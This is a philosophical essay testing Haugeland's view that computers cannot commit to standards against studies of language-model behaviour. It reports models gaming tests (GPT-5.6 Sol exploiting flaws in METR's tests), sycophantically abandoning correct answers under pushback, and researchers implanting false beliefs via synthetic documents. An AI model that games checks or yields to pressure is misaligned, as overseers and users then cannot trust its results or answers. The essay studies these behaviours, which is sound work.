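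Lemelin thinks care transforms understanding in the same way. He denies that a model and a reader do the same thing by different means. People who credit machines with understanding often defend that view by pointing out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Lemelin describes a biologist who studies cell division. If she cares about getting it right, she can't draw the boundary of a cell wherever it suits her. She has to pay attention to what she sees and to what her discipline counts as possible, and how well she does this affects her aims, her self-esteem and her life with other people. Lemelin thinks her care makes it possible for there to be cells for her to observe, and is not just a feeling that accompanies her observations. He says language models have no objects to understand because they don't care.

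This makes the claim difficult to test. If care were an extra ingredient, a machine without it should do something worse than people do. If care transforms everything, a machine could do as well as people at every task and still understand nothing. So Lemelin can't rely on performance to show that models don't care. He says they are indifferent to the stakes of what they write, and cites a lawsuit in which a mother blames a chatbot for her son's death. But a terrible reply is weak evidence of indifference, because people who care can also misjudge what to say, and following a safe script can prevent such replies without any care.

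Haugeland's own argument contains a better test. Whether the chemist is prepared for breakdown depends on what she would do if tin kept behaving in ways her theory rules out, and we could ask the same about a machine. We don't need a transformative theory to ask whether something is committed in this sense, though such a theory may correctly describe how caring affects people.

### Refusing a rule

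In the Haugeland and Pagondiotis interview, the second argument starts from what it is to follow a rule. Every physical object follows rules in the sense that the moon keeps to a regular orbit. A more interesting kind of rule-follower can take in many different rules, written in a language or code, and act on whichever it receives. Computers can do this, and so can people up to a point, but people can also choose whether to follow a rule. A higher-priority program on a computer can stop another from running, as a secure operating system does, but the machine can't refuse to run the program with the highest priority.

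Suppose a nurse refuses her manager's order to record in a patient's chart a midnight check that never happened. Haugeland thinks that people who refuse out of love, faith or conscience are deciding who they are. He calls "absurd, and even vile" the suggestion that they are just following a higher-priority rule, which in the nurse's case might be "never falsify a record".

This expresses how strongly he felt, but it isn't an argument. He could have argued that rules can't settle every question about how to apply them. The nurse might write something false in a chart if a true entry would help a violent husband find his wife. We can add this exception to her rule, and another rule about when to make exceptions, but she would still have to judge whether that rule applied tonight. At some point she has to act without a further rule to guide her, so her refusal can't consist entirely of following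 rules.

Wittgenstein made a similar point, and I think it is correct, but it applies to computers too. A processor (the part of a computer that carries out instructions) doesn't look up a rule for carrying out an instruction, because its circuits carry it out directly. Haugeland would say that, unlike the processor, the nurse uses judgement when there are no more rules to follow. He is surely right about the processor, but his view of the Chinese room suggests that the processor is the wrong thing to compare with the nurse.

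### Why Haugeland rejected the Chinese room

In *Minds Brains Programs* (1980), Searle imagines being locked in a room with Chinese writing and English instructions for manipulating it. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions so well that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer that only manipulates symbols as he does doesn't understand Chinese either.

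Haugeland agrees that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but thinks this is "quite beside the point". The man is doing the processor's job, and the processor is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, a store of common-sense knowledge in Chinese, and a way of receiving and sending sentences. Researchers hoped that the whole system would understand Chinese, and nobody had claimed that the processor would. The system never worked, but not because a man could take over one of its jobs.

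Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and the store of knowledge and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But it doesn't follow that the system fails to understand, since a man is not the system he is running. Having two speakers in one head may seem strange, but the example already assumes something strange, which is that a man could memorise enough rules to hold any conversation in a language he can't read.

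Haugeland's objection to Searle causes trouble for his argument about refusal. If the processor doesn't have to understand Chinese for the system to understand it, the processor doesn't have to be able to refuse a rule for the system to refuse one. Suppose the system compares an order with everything else it has stored and declines to carry it out. The processor has executed every instruction that led to this. When the nurse refuses, each of her nerve cells also follows the laws of nature. If that doesn't prevent her from refusing, the fact that the processor executes every instruction doesn't prevent the system from refusing.

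A computer that always runs its program can still break other rules. When a chess program has a bug, the processor may execute every line perfectly and still move a bishop to a square of the wrong colour. Haugeland needs to show that a machine can't take a stand on rules about what it should do, such as the rules of chess. Its inability to disobey its program, which determines only what it will do, doesn't show this.

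His best reply is that the system declines an order because its programmers arranged for it to. People also depend on mechanisms they didn't choose, such as the nurse's cells, but nobody gave those cells their instructions.

This difference is real, but it concerns only where a tendency came from. The nurse's parents may have deliberately raised her to be honest, but that doesn't make her refusal theirs. It would be less clearly hers if she couldn't examine what they taught her and reject some of it. So we should ask whether a machine can examine and reject what its makers gave it.

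### Trained networks

Haugeland's main target was the kind of machine whose programmers write out its knowledge and rules. A language model also has a program, but that program mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers. It contains no line about honesty or about Chinese. The model's output depends on weights learned in training, and even its developers can't read most of them as rules. We can therefore learn very little from the "highest-priority program" about which requests the model will carry out.

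A defender of Haugeland can reply that the model can't refuse its weights any more than an older machine could refuse its program. Keshet (2026) argues along these lines in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. A language model can give different answers to the same question because a procedure called sampling picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. Keshet argues that this variation comes from chance and so doesn't show that the model makes choices.

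Suppose a model must answer yes or no when asked to help falsify a chart, and it assigns a probability of 30 per cent to "yes" and 70 per cent to "no". Developers can make the answer less random by lowering a setting called temperature. Halving the temperature from its usual value of 1 squares both probabilities and then rescales them to add up to 100 per cent.

| Setting | Chance of "yes" | Chance of "no" |
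| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1 | 30% | 70% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 16% | 84% |
| Always take the likelier token | 0% | 100% |

Nobody would say the model becomes more or less responsible for its answer as someone turns this dial. Keshet is right that sampling isn't choosing. But if the model does anything like choosing, it must do so before sampling, when it computes that "no" is more likely. Similarly, a person whose hand sometimes slips when she signs her name can still have decided to sign.

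Keshet also argues that responsibility requires commitment, and that commitment requires *intrinsic intentionality*. A system has intrinsic intentionality if its states are about things without anyone's interpretation and have meaning for the system itself. Keshet thinks that language models lack this, including those that write out steps of reasoning before they answer. Haugeland argued in the opposite direction, from a lack of commitment to a lack of original intentionality. Both connections could hold, but it would be circular to use each lack to establish the other without independent support. For that support, Keshet relies partly on Searle, whose argument Haugeland rejected, and partly on Harnad's question about how symbols get their meaning, to which teleosemantics offers an answer.

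### Standards in the brain

Human beings are the clearest example of things that can commit to a standard, and many scientists think that brains compute. The philosopher Matteo Colombo argued in 2010 that neuroscience could begin to explain how brains make such commitment possible. He proposed that the standards that determine which objects a brain can represent reflect the statistics of the environments in which its sensory systems evolved and developed.

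For example, when a ball rolls behind a sofa, it usually comes out at the other end, still the same colour. A brain that has developed among such objects will expect this and treat most other conceivable sequences as unlikely. This resembles Haugeland's excluded zone, because the brain could register many things but expects few of them.

An obvious objection is that this changes the meaning of "commitment". Like the list that Anscombe's detective keeps, the brain's expectations record what usually happens and change when something else happens. In the tilt after-effect, which the psychologist James Gibson studied in the 1930s, people who have looked at slightly tilted lines for a while see a vertical line as tilted the other way. Their visual systems have only adjusted to the tilted lines, whereas Haugeland's chemist insists on her law.

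Colombo foresaw the objection and answered it by appealing to "florid, self-conscious representing". People can know that they are representing something, as a woman does when she draws a map and then wonders whether it is accurate. If she can think about one of her expectations in this way, she can defend it or decide to give it up.

This brings Colombo much closer to what Haugeland meant, but his account now depends mostly on the self-conscious part, which the statistics of the environment don't explain. He claimed only to have begun an account of what enables commitment, and a brain could enable commitment without its expectations being commitments. Even so, his proposal poses some difficulty for Haugeland, because if brains make commitment possible by computing, we would need a reason to think that no other computing machine could.

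### Arguments from what a machine lacks

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, are suspicious of arguments that a system has no mind because it lacks something. They call these arguments "games of lack" and discuss eight of them, including arguments that ChatGPT lacks a body, intrinsic intentionality, or wellbeing. One can reply that ChatGPT does have the thing in question, or that a mind doesn't need it. One can also reverse the argument. If understanding requires caring, and ChatGPT understands, then ChatGPT must care.

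Cappelen and Dever also criticise people who conclude from how a language model works that it is "just" autocomplete. They point out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A more careful sceptic might say that predicting text explains everything a model does. They reply that nobody has shown this. They add that if "everything" includes understanding, the sceptic has admitted that the model understands, and if "everything" excludes understanding, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

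That last reply is too quick. Someone who knows how a conjuring trick works can explain why the coin seemed to vanish without admitting that it did. A sceptic could likewise explain why a model seems to understand without admitting that it does. But she would have to give that explanation, and "it predicts text" is not enough, because predicting text well may require many other abilities.

Haugeland argued that a thinker needs care because standards exclude nothing unless somebody upholds them. He can therefore say that he didn't just pick care from a list of human qualities and notice that computers lack it. His argument has gaps, but Cappelen and Dever can't dismiss it just because it concludes that thinkers need something machines are supposed to lack.

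Arguing that ChatGPT cares because it understands works only if we are surer that it understands than that it doesn't care. Cappelen and Dever start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a request for the capital of France, and argue that these are neither loose talk nor pretence. But if a driver who says her satnav knows the way home became convinced that knowing requires caring, she would probably take back "knows" rather than conclude that the satnav cares whether she gets there. ChatGPT does far more than a satnav, so "understands" is harder to take back, but someone who accepts Haugeland's argument can still do so.

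### Commitment as a social status

Perhaps commitment doesn't depend on caring. Robert Brandom, a former colleague of Haugeland's at Pittsburgh, treats it as something like a debt. A woman who borrows ten pounds owes the money however she feels about it. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom holds that someone who makes a claim takes on an obligation of this sort. If she says that a flag is red, she is committed to its being coloured and to its not being green, and she owes a reason to anyone who challenges her. Other people are entitled to repeat what she said and refer doubters to her. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments. A parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things is not committed to anything, because it can't take part in any of this.

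*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) applies similar ideas to machines. A program that writes captions for photographs *conforms* to a norm if it produces "there is a tiger" when there is a tiger in the picture. To *participate* in the norm, it would have to treat the norm as a reason that people can ask for, give and dispute. If someone says the animal is a leopard, a participant can reply that leopards have spots and this animal has stripes.

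People can also dispute the norm itself. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court decided whether tomatoes were vegetables for the purposes of a tax. Botanists class them as fruit, but the court followed ordinary usage. A program couldn't have settled the case by matching the correct labels, since the dispute was about which label was correct. Schlangen cites a study of several languages in which people tried to sort out smaller disputes and misunderstandings about once every 1.4 minutes of conversation.

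Schlangen thought that the language systems of 2022 could only conform to norms. Today's chatbots can defend a claim when challenged, withdraw it, and discuss whether a tomato is a fruit. People also treat them as answerable. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), a thesis on real conversations with chatbots, describes users who contradict a chatbot's false claims or test it with questions they already know the answer to. Much of what Schlangen calls participation therefore already happens, at least on the surface.

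But Schlangen also says that a system can't "suffer the consequences" of a mistake, so the organisation that uses it has to take over its commitments. Air Canada had to do this when its chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him.

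In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. Further training may give a model's outputs that function, but they think people cannot sanction current models. They allow that a person can use an AI system to make assertions on the person's behalf.

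When a colleague keeps saying false things, people stop believing her and she usually minds, but it makes no obvious difference to a chatbot if its users stop believing it. Developers might retrain the chatbot, but changing what it says is not the same as sanctioning it. A surgeon can change a patient's behaviour without holding him responsible for anything. A sanction works partly because the person sanctioned would rather avoid it. So although Brandom's notion of commitment seemed not to require caring, we may need caring to explain how anyone can hold a speaker to a commitment.

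Making the owner responsible also leaves out what the speaker owes the hearer. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that the commitments people take on in speaking are directed, meaning that a particular speaker owes them to a particular hearer. Moffatt could get his money from the airline, but a passenger whom a clerk gave false information could also say "you told me" to the clerk, who could apologise or explain. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

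Mallory (2023) takes the first option in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, arguing that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless and that users make believe that they mean something. People can still learn from the outputs, as they do from scientific instruments. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) suggests a middle position between accepting and denying that chatbots assert things, on which they make *proto-assertions*, as small children do before they have fully mastered assertion. This would put a chatbot in the position of the one-year-old who calls a cow "doggie". But the child will soon be embarrassed by her mistakes and start to correct herself, and a chatbot may never reach that stage.

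Haugeland could accept most of this and still say that being held to a standard is different from holding oneself to it. In his example of greetings, the villagers' agreement makes a nod count as a greeting. Their agreement could also make a chatbot count as owing an apology, but it couldn't make the chatbot recheck its answer when nobody had complained.

### Having something to lose

Many *enactivist* philosophers, including Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson, trace the first signs of mind to the fact that even a bacterium, which has no social status, can die. A bacterium constantly rebuilds itself from materials it takes in, and if it stops, it falls apart. Sugar is good for it because it needs sugar to go on existing, not because anybody has decided that sugar is good. On this view, only a system that has to keep itself going has anything at stake. A thermostat has nothing at stake because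 it doesn't need the room to be warm to go on existing.

Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger’s Bots* (2023) offers a similar explanation of Haugeland's remark that computers don't give a damn. It argues that computers don't care where their next hour of electricity will come from or whether somebody will switch them off. People have to get things right because they can die if they don't. The essay suggests that developers could eventually produce machines that care by selecting the better ones over many generations, much as farmers breed animals.

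Some researchers have tried to build machines with needs. In 2000 Ezequiel Di Paolo used simulated evolution to produce robots that moved towards lights while keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within certain limits. The connections between neurons changed only when the activity went outside those limits. He then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, a change they had not faced while evolving. At first they moved away from the lights, but some eventually learned to approach them again. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed making robots out of soft materials that can register damage, and giving them the task of keeping their own bodies in good condition. They thought that such a robot might have something like feelings, and that its actions would matter to it.

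An enactivist can object that Di Paolo's robots had nothing to lose. He chose the limits, and a robot that went outside them would not have fallen apart. A robot vacuum cleaner that goes back to its charger when its battery is low has nothing to lose either. If it gets stuck under a bed for a month, someone can charge it and it will work as before, whereas a bacterium that runs out of energy for long enough can't be started again. Engineers could try to build a machine as fragile as a bacterium, and whether they would succeed seems to be a practical question.

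But having a stake doesn't make something committed to a standard. Some bacteria swim towards methylaspartate, a chemical they can detect but can't use as food. Nothing suggests that they then check whether they have misjudged it. Hutto and Myin, who are themselves enactivists, hold in *Evolving Enactivism* (2017) that the most basic minds are directed at things without having any content. If so, a bacterium can go wrong by wasting its energy, and can even die, but it can't misrepresent anything, because it has no state that could be false.

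Lemelin doesn't accept the biological reading of Haugeland, because the death Haugeland wrote about is the collapse of a way of understanding the world. On Lemelin's reading, a machine that feared running out of battery would be no closer to what Haugeland had in mind, but one that could lose its whole way of understanding the world might be closer, even if it had nothing to fear from being switched off.

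A stake in survival can even work against commitment to a standard. If a machine had to earn its electricity by answering questions about the moons of Jupiter, and customers paid more for answers that flattered their theories, its need for electricity would be a reason to give them those answers. A chemist with a private income is better placed to accept whatever results she gets, because her living doesn't depend on them.

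A scientist needs to be committed to a standard even when nobody else would notice that a result conflicts with her theory. Haugeland believed that a computer could never have this commitment. But his point about programs concerns the processor, and in 1979 he claimed only that nothing mattered to the machines of that time. A trained network might have this commitment without having a body or anything to lose. The way to test this is to give the network conflicting results and see what it does.

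## How language models behave when a standard is violated

Much of what Haugeland means by commitment shows in what a person does. Someone who knew nothing about the chemist's feelings could still look for four signs that she was committed to her theory of burning:

1. She notices, without anyone pointing it out, that the heavier powder conflicts with her other findings.
2. She rechecks the findings, for instance by weighing the powder on another balance.
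3. If one finding turns out to be faulty, she retracts it and keeps the theory.
4. If every check confirms the conflict, and this goes on for long enough, she gives up the theory.

A chemist who drops a finding whenever a colleague disapproves isn't committed, and neither is one who never drops a finding. Researchers who count only cases of giving in too easily can therefore mistake stubbornness for commitment.

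### Noticing a conflict

Chess has explicit standards, so violations are easy to produce. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested language models on 500 chess positions that break the rules, 369 of them in more than one way. Each model had instructions to check the position and, if it was illegal, to describe the violation and leave the evaluation blank. Rejection rates ranged from 44.2 to 96.0 per cent across the models. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a violation but evaluated the position anyway.

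An interpretivist can predict the best of these models quite well by supposing that it knows the rules, but supposing the same of the worst would mislead her more than half the time. A functionalist would ask whether the states that make a model reject illegal positions also guide its moves. A follower of Haugeland will point out that the models were only following the prompt, whereas a player who sees her bishop on the wrong colour objects without being asked. He can add that nobody thinks python-chess is committed to chess, although this ordinary software, which the researchers used to confirm that the positions were illegal, rejects all 500.

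Counts of illegal moves are harder to interpret. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) gave models a complete list of the legal moves at every turn, and more models still lost through illegal moves at chess than at simpler games. But some illegal moves are only errors of notation, not attempts to make a move the rules forbid. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports malformed moves in 14.4 per cent of Claude Opus's answers and in 0.07 per cent of GPT-5's when it reasoned at moderate length.

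### Contradictory answers

We need to know whether a model ought to avoid contradictions in its beliefs before we ask whether it notices them. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call a toaster *arational* because the norms of rationality don't apply to it, and a person with contradictory beliefs *irrational* because the norms apply to her and she fails to meet them. They argue that a model that has only learned to predict text is arational. Its internal states only have to help it predict the next word, and since people contradict one another in print, a model may predict well by contradicting itself.

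Hofweber and colleagues think further training that rewards true answers changes this. They argue that truth then becomes part of what the states are for, and since two contradictory states can't both be true, the norm against contradiction applies. This argument is close to the teleosemantic one about Lima and has the same weakness. Raters can only reward what they believe to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge.

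They also propose a way to measure a model's credence, or how strongly it believes something. One asks the model whether p is true and adds up the probabilities it gives to all the ways of saying yes and all the ways of saying no, leaving out evasive replies.

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Suppose a model, asked whether Lima is south of the equator, assigns 60 per cent to "yes", 20 per cent to "no" and 20 per cent to changing the subject. Its credence is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. Asked whether Lima is *not* south of the equator, it assigns 40 per cent each to "yes" and "no", for a credence of 0.5. The two credences should add up to 1, but their sum is 1.25.

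This makes the model less accurate than it could be, whatever the facts are. A common measure, the Brier score, counts a truth as 1 and a falsehood as 0, and adds up the squared distances between these values and the credences, so lower scores are better. The model scores 0.31 if Lima is in the south and 0.81 if it isn't. With credences of 0.625 and 0.375, it would have scored 0.28 or 0.78, which is better in both cases. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every case. So anything that aims at the truth has a reason to be coherent, whether or not it cares.

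Finding out whether a model meets the norm is harder. A model that contradicts itself may have failed to be rational, or it may have correctly learned contradictory text. To separate these explanations, Hofweber's group trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose consistency they could control. They report that the model's probabilities seemed to follow the degree of inconsistency in the text, but that methods for changing its beliefs fell far short of ideal reasoning.

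Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 240 first-person stories about moral choices. Some prompts asked whether the action was wrong, and others whether it was acceptable. A consistent model would say yes to exactly one of these questions about each story. After a user pushed back, answers shifted towards "no", even though "no" means the action is acceptable in reply to the first question and unacceptable in reply to the second.

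An interpretivist may treat the shift as noise obscuring a real moral view, or decide that "no" often just expresses reluctance. On a functionalist account, a state that produces "no" to either question isn't functioning as a moral belief at that moment. But Huang and Zhang asked the two questions in separate conversations, so neither conversation contained a conflict for the model to notice. A test for the first sign of commitment would have to put both answers in one conversation, without comment, and check whether the model points out the conflict.

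### Rechecking after an objection

A user who replies "Are you sure?" has given the model no reason to change its answer, but perhaps some reason to check it. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions with four options. He answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let the model write something before it chose again. These are results for questions from MMLU, a large test of academic and professional subjects:

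| Model | Longest reply allowed, in tokens | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

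The changes for OLMo-2, and the loss of 1.3 points, are small enough to be due to chance. When allowed a full reply, both Qwen models corrected 43 per cent of their wrong answers. A model that switched every wrong answer to another option at random would have corrected only a third, so something in the replies led towards the right option. However, the models gave their first answers without written reasoning, so some of the gain may come from the extra writing rather than the objection.

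Whether an objection improves a model's accuracy overall depends on how often its first answers were right, because a more accurate model has more right answers to lose. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones it corrects and *k* the share of right ones it gives up, accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 0.057.

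Lee also examined the models' internal activity. With short replies, the activity that predicted which wrong answers a model would correct also helped to predict which right answers it would give up, as if the model had a single tendency to change its answer. With long replies this connection disappeared. Lee then altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, while it was answering without reasoning, to make it keep its answers. The share of right answers it gave up fell from 6.1 per cent to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8 per cent to 1.5 per cent. A functionalist can reasonably conclude that checking an answer and clinging to it are different states, and that the Qwen models have something like the first only when they can write long replies.

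*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less encouraging result: empty challenges made models give up right answers without correcting wrong ones. The paper mainly concerns short factual answers, which may explain the difference, since a person can redo a sum but seldom corrects a misremembered date by thinking about it for longer.

In an experiment by Laban and colleagues, cited in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), older models reversed about 46 per cent of their answers after a simple "are you sure?". Some models of late 2026 are much firmer. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student presents a correct solution to a problem about the forces in a truss (a framework of bars) and insists that it is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the solution in 98.5 per cent of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 96.5, Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5 and Claude Opus 5 in 90.5, whereas the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro did so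 in 70.5. But Claude Fable 5.1 solved only 86.0 per cent of the problems itself, so it must have confirmed some solutions to problems it had got wrong. Perhaps checking is easier than solving, or perhaps it sometimes accepted the written solution without checking it.

Models do worse in longer conversations. In *FIGS* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol broke the researchers' rule about resisting pressure in 178 of 390 conversations, and Grok 4.6 broke it in 54. The kind of pressure also matters. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, GPT-5 mini changed its moral verdict 38.1 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opposing opinion than in the same conversation without it, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild objection. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave way more to the objection (21.7 points) than to the opinion (13.1), and Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts. To predict these models, an interpretivist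 therefore has to attribute something more specific to each than a degree of firmness. She might say that GPT-5 mini gives weight to other people's moral opinions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 takes an objection as a sign of error.

A model that changes its moral verdict has not necessarily made a mistake, but arithmetic problems have right answers. On these, Huang and Zhang report that one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without any written working. A follower of Haugeland should care more about this difference than about how often either model changed its answers, because only the first model did anything like rechecking. He should be less impressed by their finding that planting a rationale for a moral verdict in the conversation made some models keep the verdict, because filler of the same length that merely claimed careful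 thought had much of the same effect.

Models' tendency to yield seems to come partly from the later stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that when users sent released models a bare "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the models gave up between 6 and 52 per cent of even the correct answers they held most firmly. The researchers concluded that this was not simply an amplified version of how the models behaved before that training. Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to the same later training to explain how a model's states could acquire the function of tracking the world, but it may also have given some of those states the function of keeping users happy.

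### Which finding to retract

A model can recheck its findings and then drop the correct one. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability exercises with incorrect suggestions added. Performance fell by an average of 34 per cent when the suggestion was another model's incorrect worked answer, compared with 11 and 7 per cent for two other kinds of suggestion. Like a reasonable person, the models responded more to an argument than to mere insistence, but they failed to find the argument's fault.

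In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately created conflicts by implanting 24 false facts, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. To implant a fact, they trained the model on 40,000 documents written as if the fact were true. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). They then gave the models tasks that depended indirectly on the fact, such as programming a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Unless the fact was absurd, the models usually answered as if it were true.

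Most of the facts also survived challenge. The researchers told the models that they had learned something false and should reason from first principles, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact for four turns. Models trained on the documents usually kept the false fact, while models that had only read it in their prompt often gave it up. More reasoning made little difference. For example, when Qwen3-32B reasoned about baking a cake, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

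Qwen flagged the conflict but kept the false belief about baking at 450°F. This is understandable, because it couldn't test the belief by baking a cake. A person who had read that temperature in thousands of recipes would defend it too. The man in the valley can walk up to the animal to check, but a model that has only its memory can compare an implanted fact only with other things it has learned.

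In a more revealing case, a model had been trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of the correct inverse square law. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. An interpretivist could say that both patterns are real and that there is no further fact about what the model believes. A functionalist could say that the model's state plays only part of the role of a belief. A follower of Haugeland would say that the model had two incompatible findings and did nothing to reconcile them, so it wasn't holding itself to any standard that ruled out having both.

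He could make a similar point about how the models acquired the false beliefs. In one version of the experiment, Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every training document saying that the document was meant to make a model believe something false. The models still came to believe the more plausible false claims, although they could easily identify the notice when asked about the documents. Hofweber and colleagues describe changes of this kind as external modifications that merely happen to a model. The chemist also has beliefs she never chose, but if she later found such a notice on her textbook, she could question what she had learned from it.

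Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to accept any fact they put in a special tag in its prompt, so that they didn't have to train a model on each fact. On simple questions about facts it had not been trained on, the model treated them as its own knowledge 86 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. But it gave these facts up under pushback more readily than models gave up facts they had been trained on individually. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag. They warn that this makes its apparent beliefs harder to trust, because it trained the model on one of the signs they were using to detect belief.

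### Reaching a score and upholding a standard

The same problem arises whenever somebody judges a model by its score. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the hours a skilled person would need. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the tests instead of doing the tasks as intended. The result was about 11.3 hours when METR counted this cheating as failure, and over 270 hours when it counted it as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement (METR, 2026).

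A programmer who wants her program to pass the tests will usually do the same things as one who wants it to work. They act differently only when a program that doesn't work can still pass. An interpretivist can say that GPT-5.6 Sol wanted to pass, and that the model still counts as a believer because this desire predicts the cheating well enough. A functionalist may count the cheating as evidence of accurate internal states, because exploiting a scoring program requires information about how it works.

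A follower of Haugeland would say that the model reached the score without upholding the standard behind it. That is true of those attempts, but it doesn't show that the model is incapable of commitment, since some students who cheat in chemistry exams later become chemists.

### Giving up a standard

None of these experiments gives a model a standard that it should give up, so they don't test the fourth sign. A suitable test would use an invented law about invented substances, so that the model couldn't find the answer in its training text. The model would run a simulated laboratory in which the law held for a long time and then seemed to fail. The apparent failure would come from a faulty instrument in some versions and from a false law in others. Rechecking would take extra work, and nobody would tell the model to do it.

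Probability gives a rough idea of how soon the model should give up the law. Suppose it starts out 99 per cent confident in the law, and an independent check shows an apparent violation one time in ten if the law is true, because instruments go wrong, and nine times in ten if it is false. The model should still be 92 per cent confident after one violation, 55 per cent after two in a row, and only 12 per cent after three. These figures depend on my assumptions, and Haugeland thought there is no rule for when to stop. But a model that dropped the law after one odd reading would clearly be too quick, and one that still defended it after twenty would be in the astrologer's position. The model would also have to realise that three readings from one faulty balance are not three independent checks.

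If a model did all this well, an interpretivist would have every reason to say that it had believed the law and changed its mind. A functionalist would agree if the behaviour came from the right internal states rather than from something like Block's list of conversations, though a follower of Haugeland could still disagree with both.

### Does Haugeland's view make a testable claim?

His best reason for refusing is that committed people have written a great deal about rechecking their instruments and abandoning their theories, so a model trained on their writing could imitate them without caring about any of it. The chess software also detects violations perfectly without being committed to anything.

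But if he would give this reply whatever a model did, then his claim that computers are not committed would have no excluded zone, meaning that no conceivable result would count against it. Haugeland made the same complaint about astrology, so his followers can hardly reject it here.

No experiment on a chatbot will settle whether original intentionality requires commitment, because that is a question about what thinking is. But the claim that computers are never committed is about particular things in the world. We judge whether people are committed largely by what they do, especially when nobody is watching and honesty is to their disadvantage. If behaviour can never be evidence that a computer is committed, a follower of Haugeland has to say what else he relies on when he credits a colleague with commitment. He can't answer that the colleague is human, because that would assume what he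 is trying to show.

He could instead predict where imitation and commitment will lead to different behaviour. Imitation should work best where the training text contains many examples of what to do, so he could predict that models will go on failing when standards are unfamiliar, when nobody asks them to check, and when hiding a conflict would earn them a better score. The cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol fits this prediction, and most of the successes came after a user had objected or a prompt had asked for a check. This support is modest, because few of the experiments tested models without such an objection or request. The rise from 70.5 to 98.5 per cent between two Gemini models is also a reason not to rely on present failures.

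If models passed such tests reliably, Haugeland should give up the claim that computers are never committed. He could still hold that thinking requires commitment, and conclude that some computers think.
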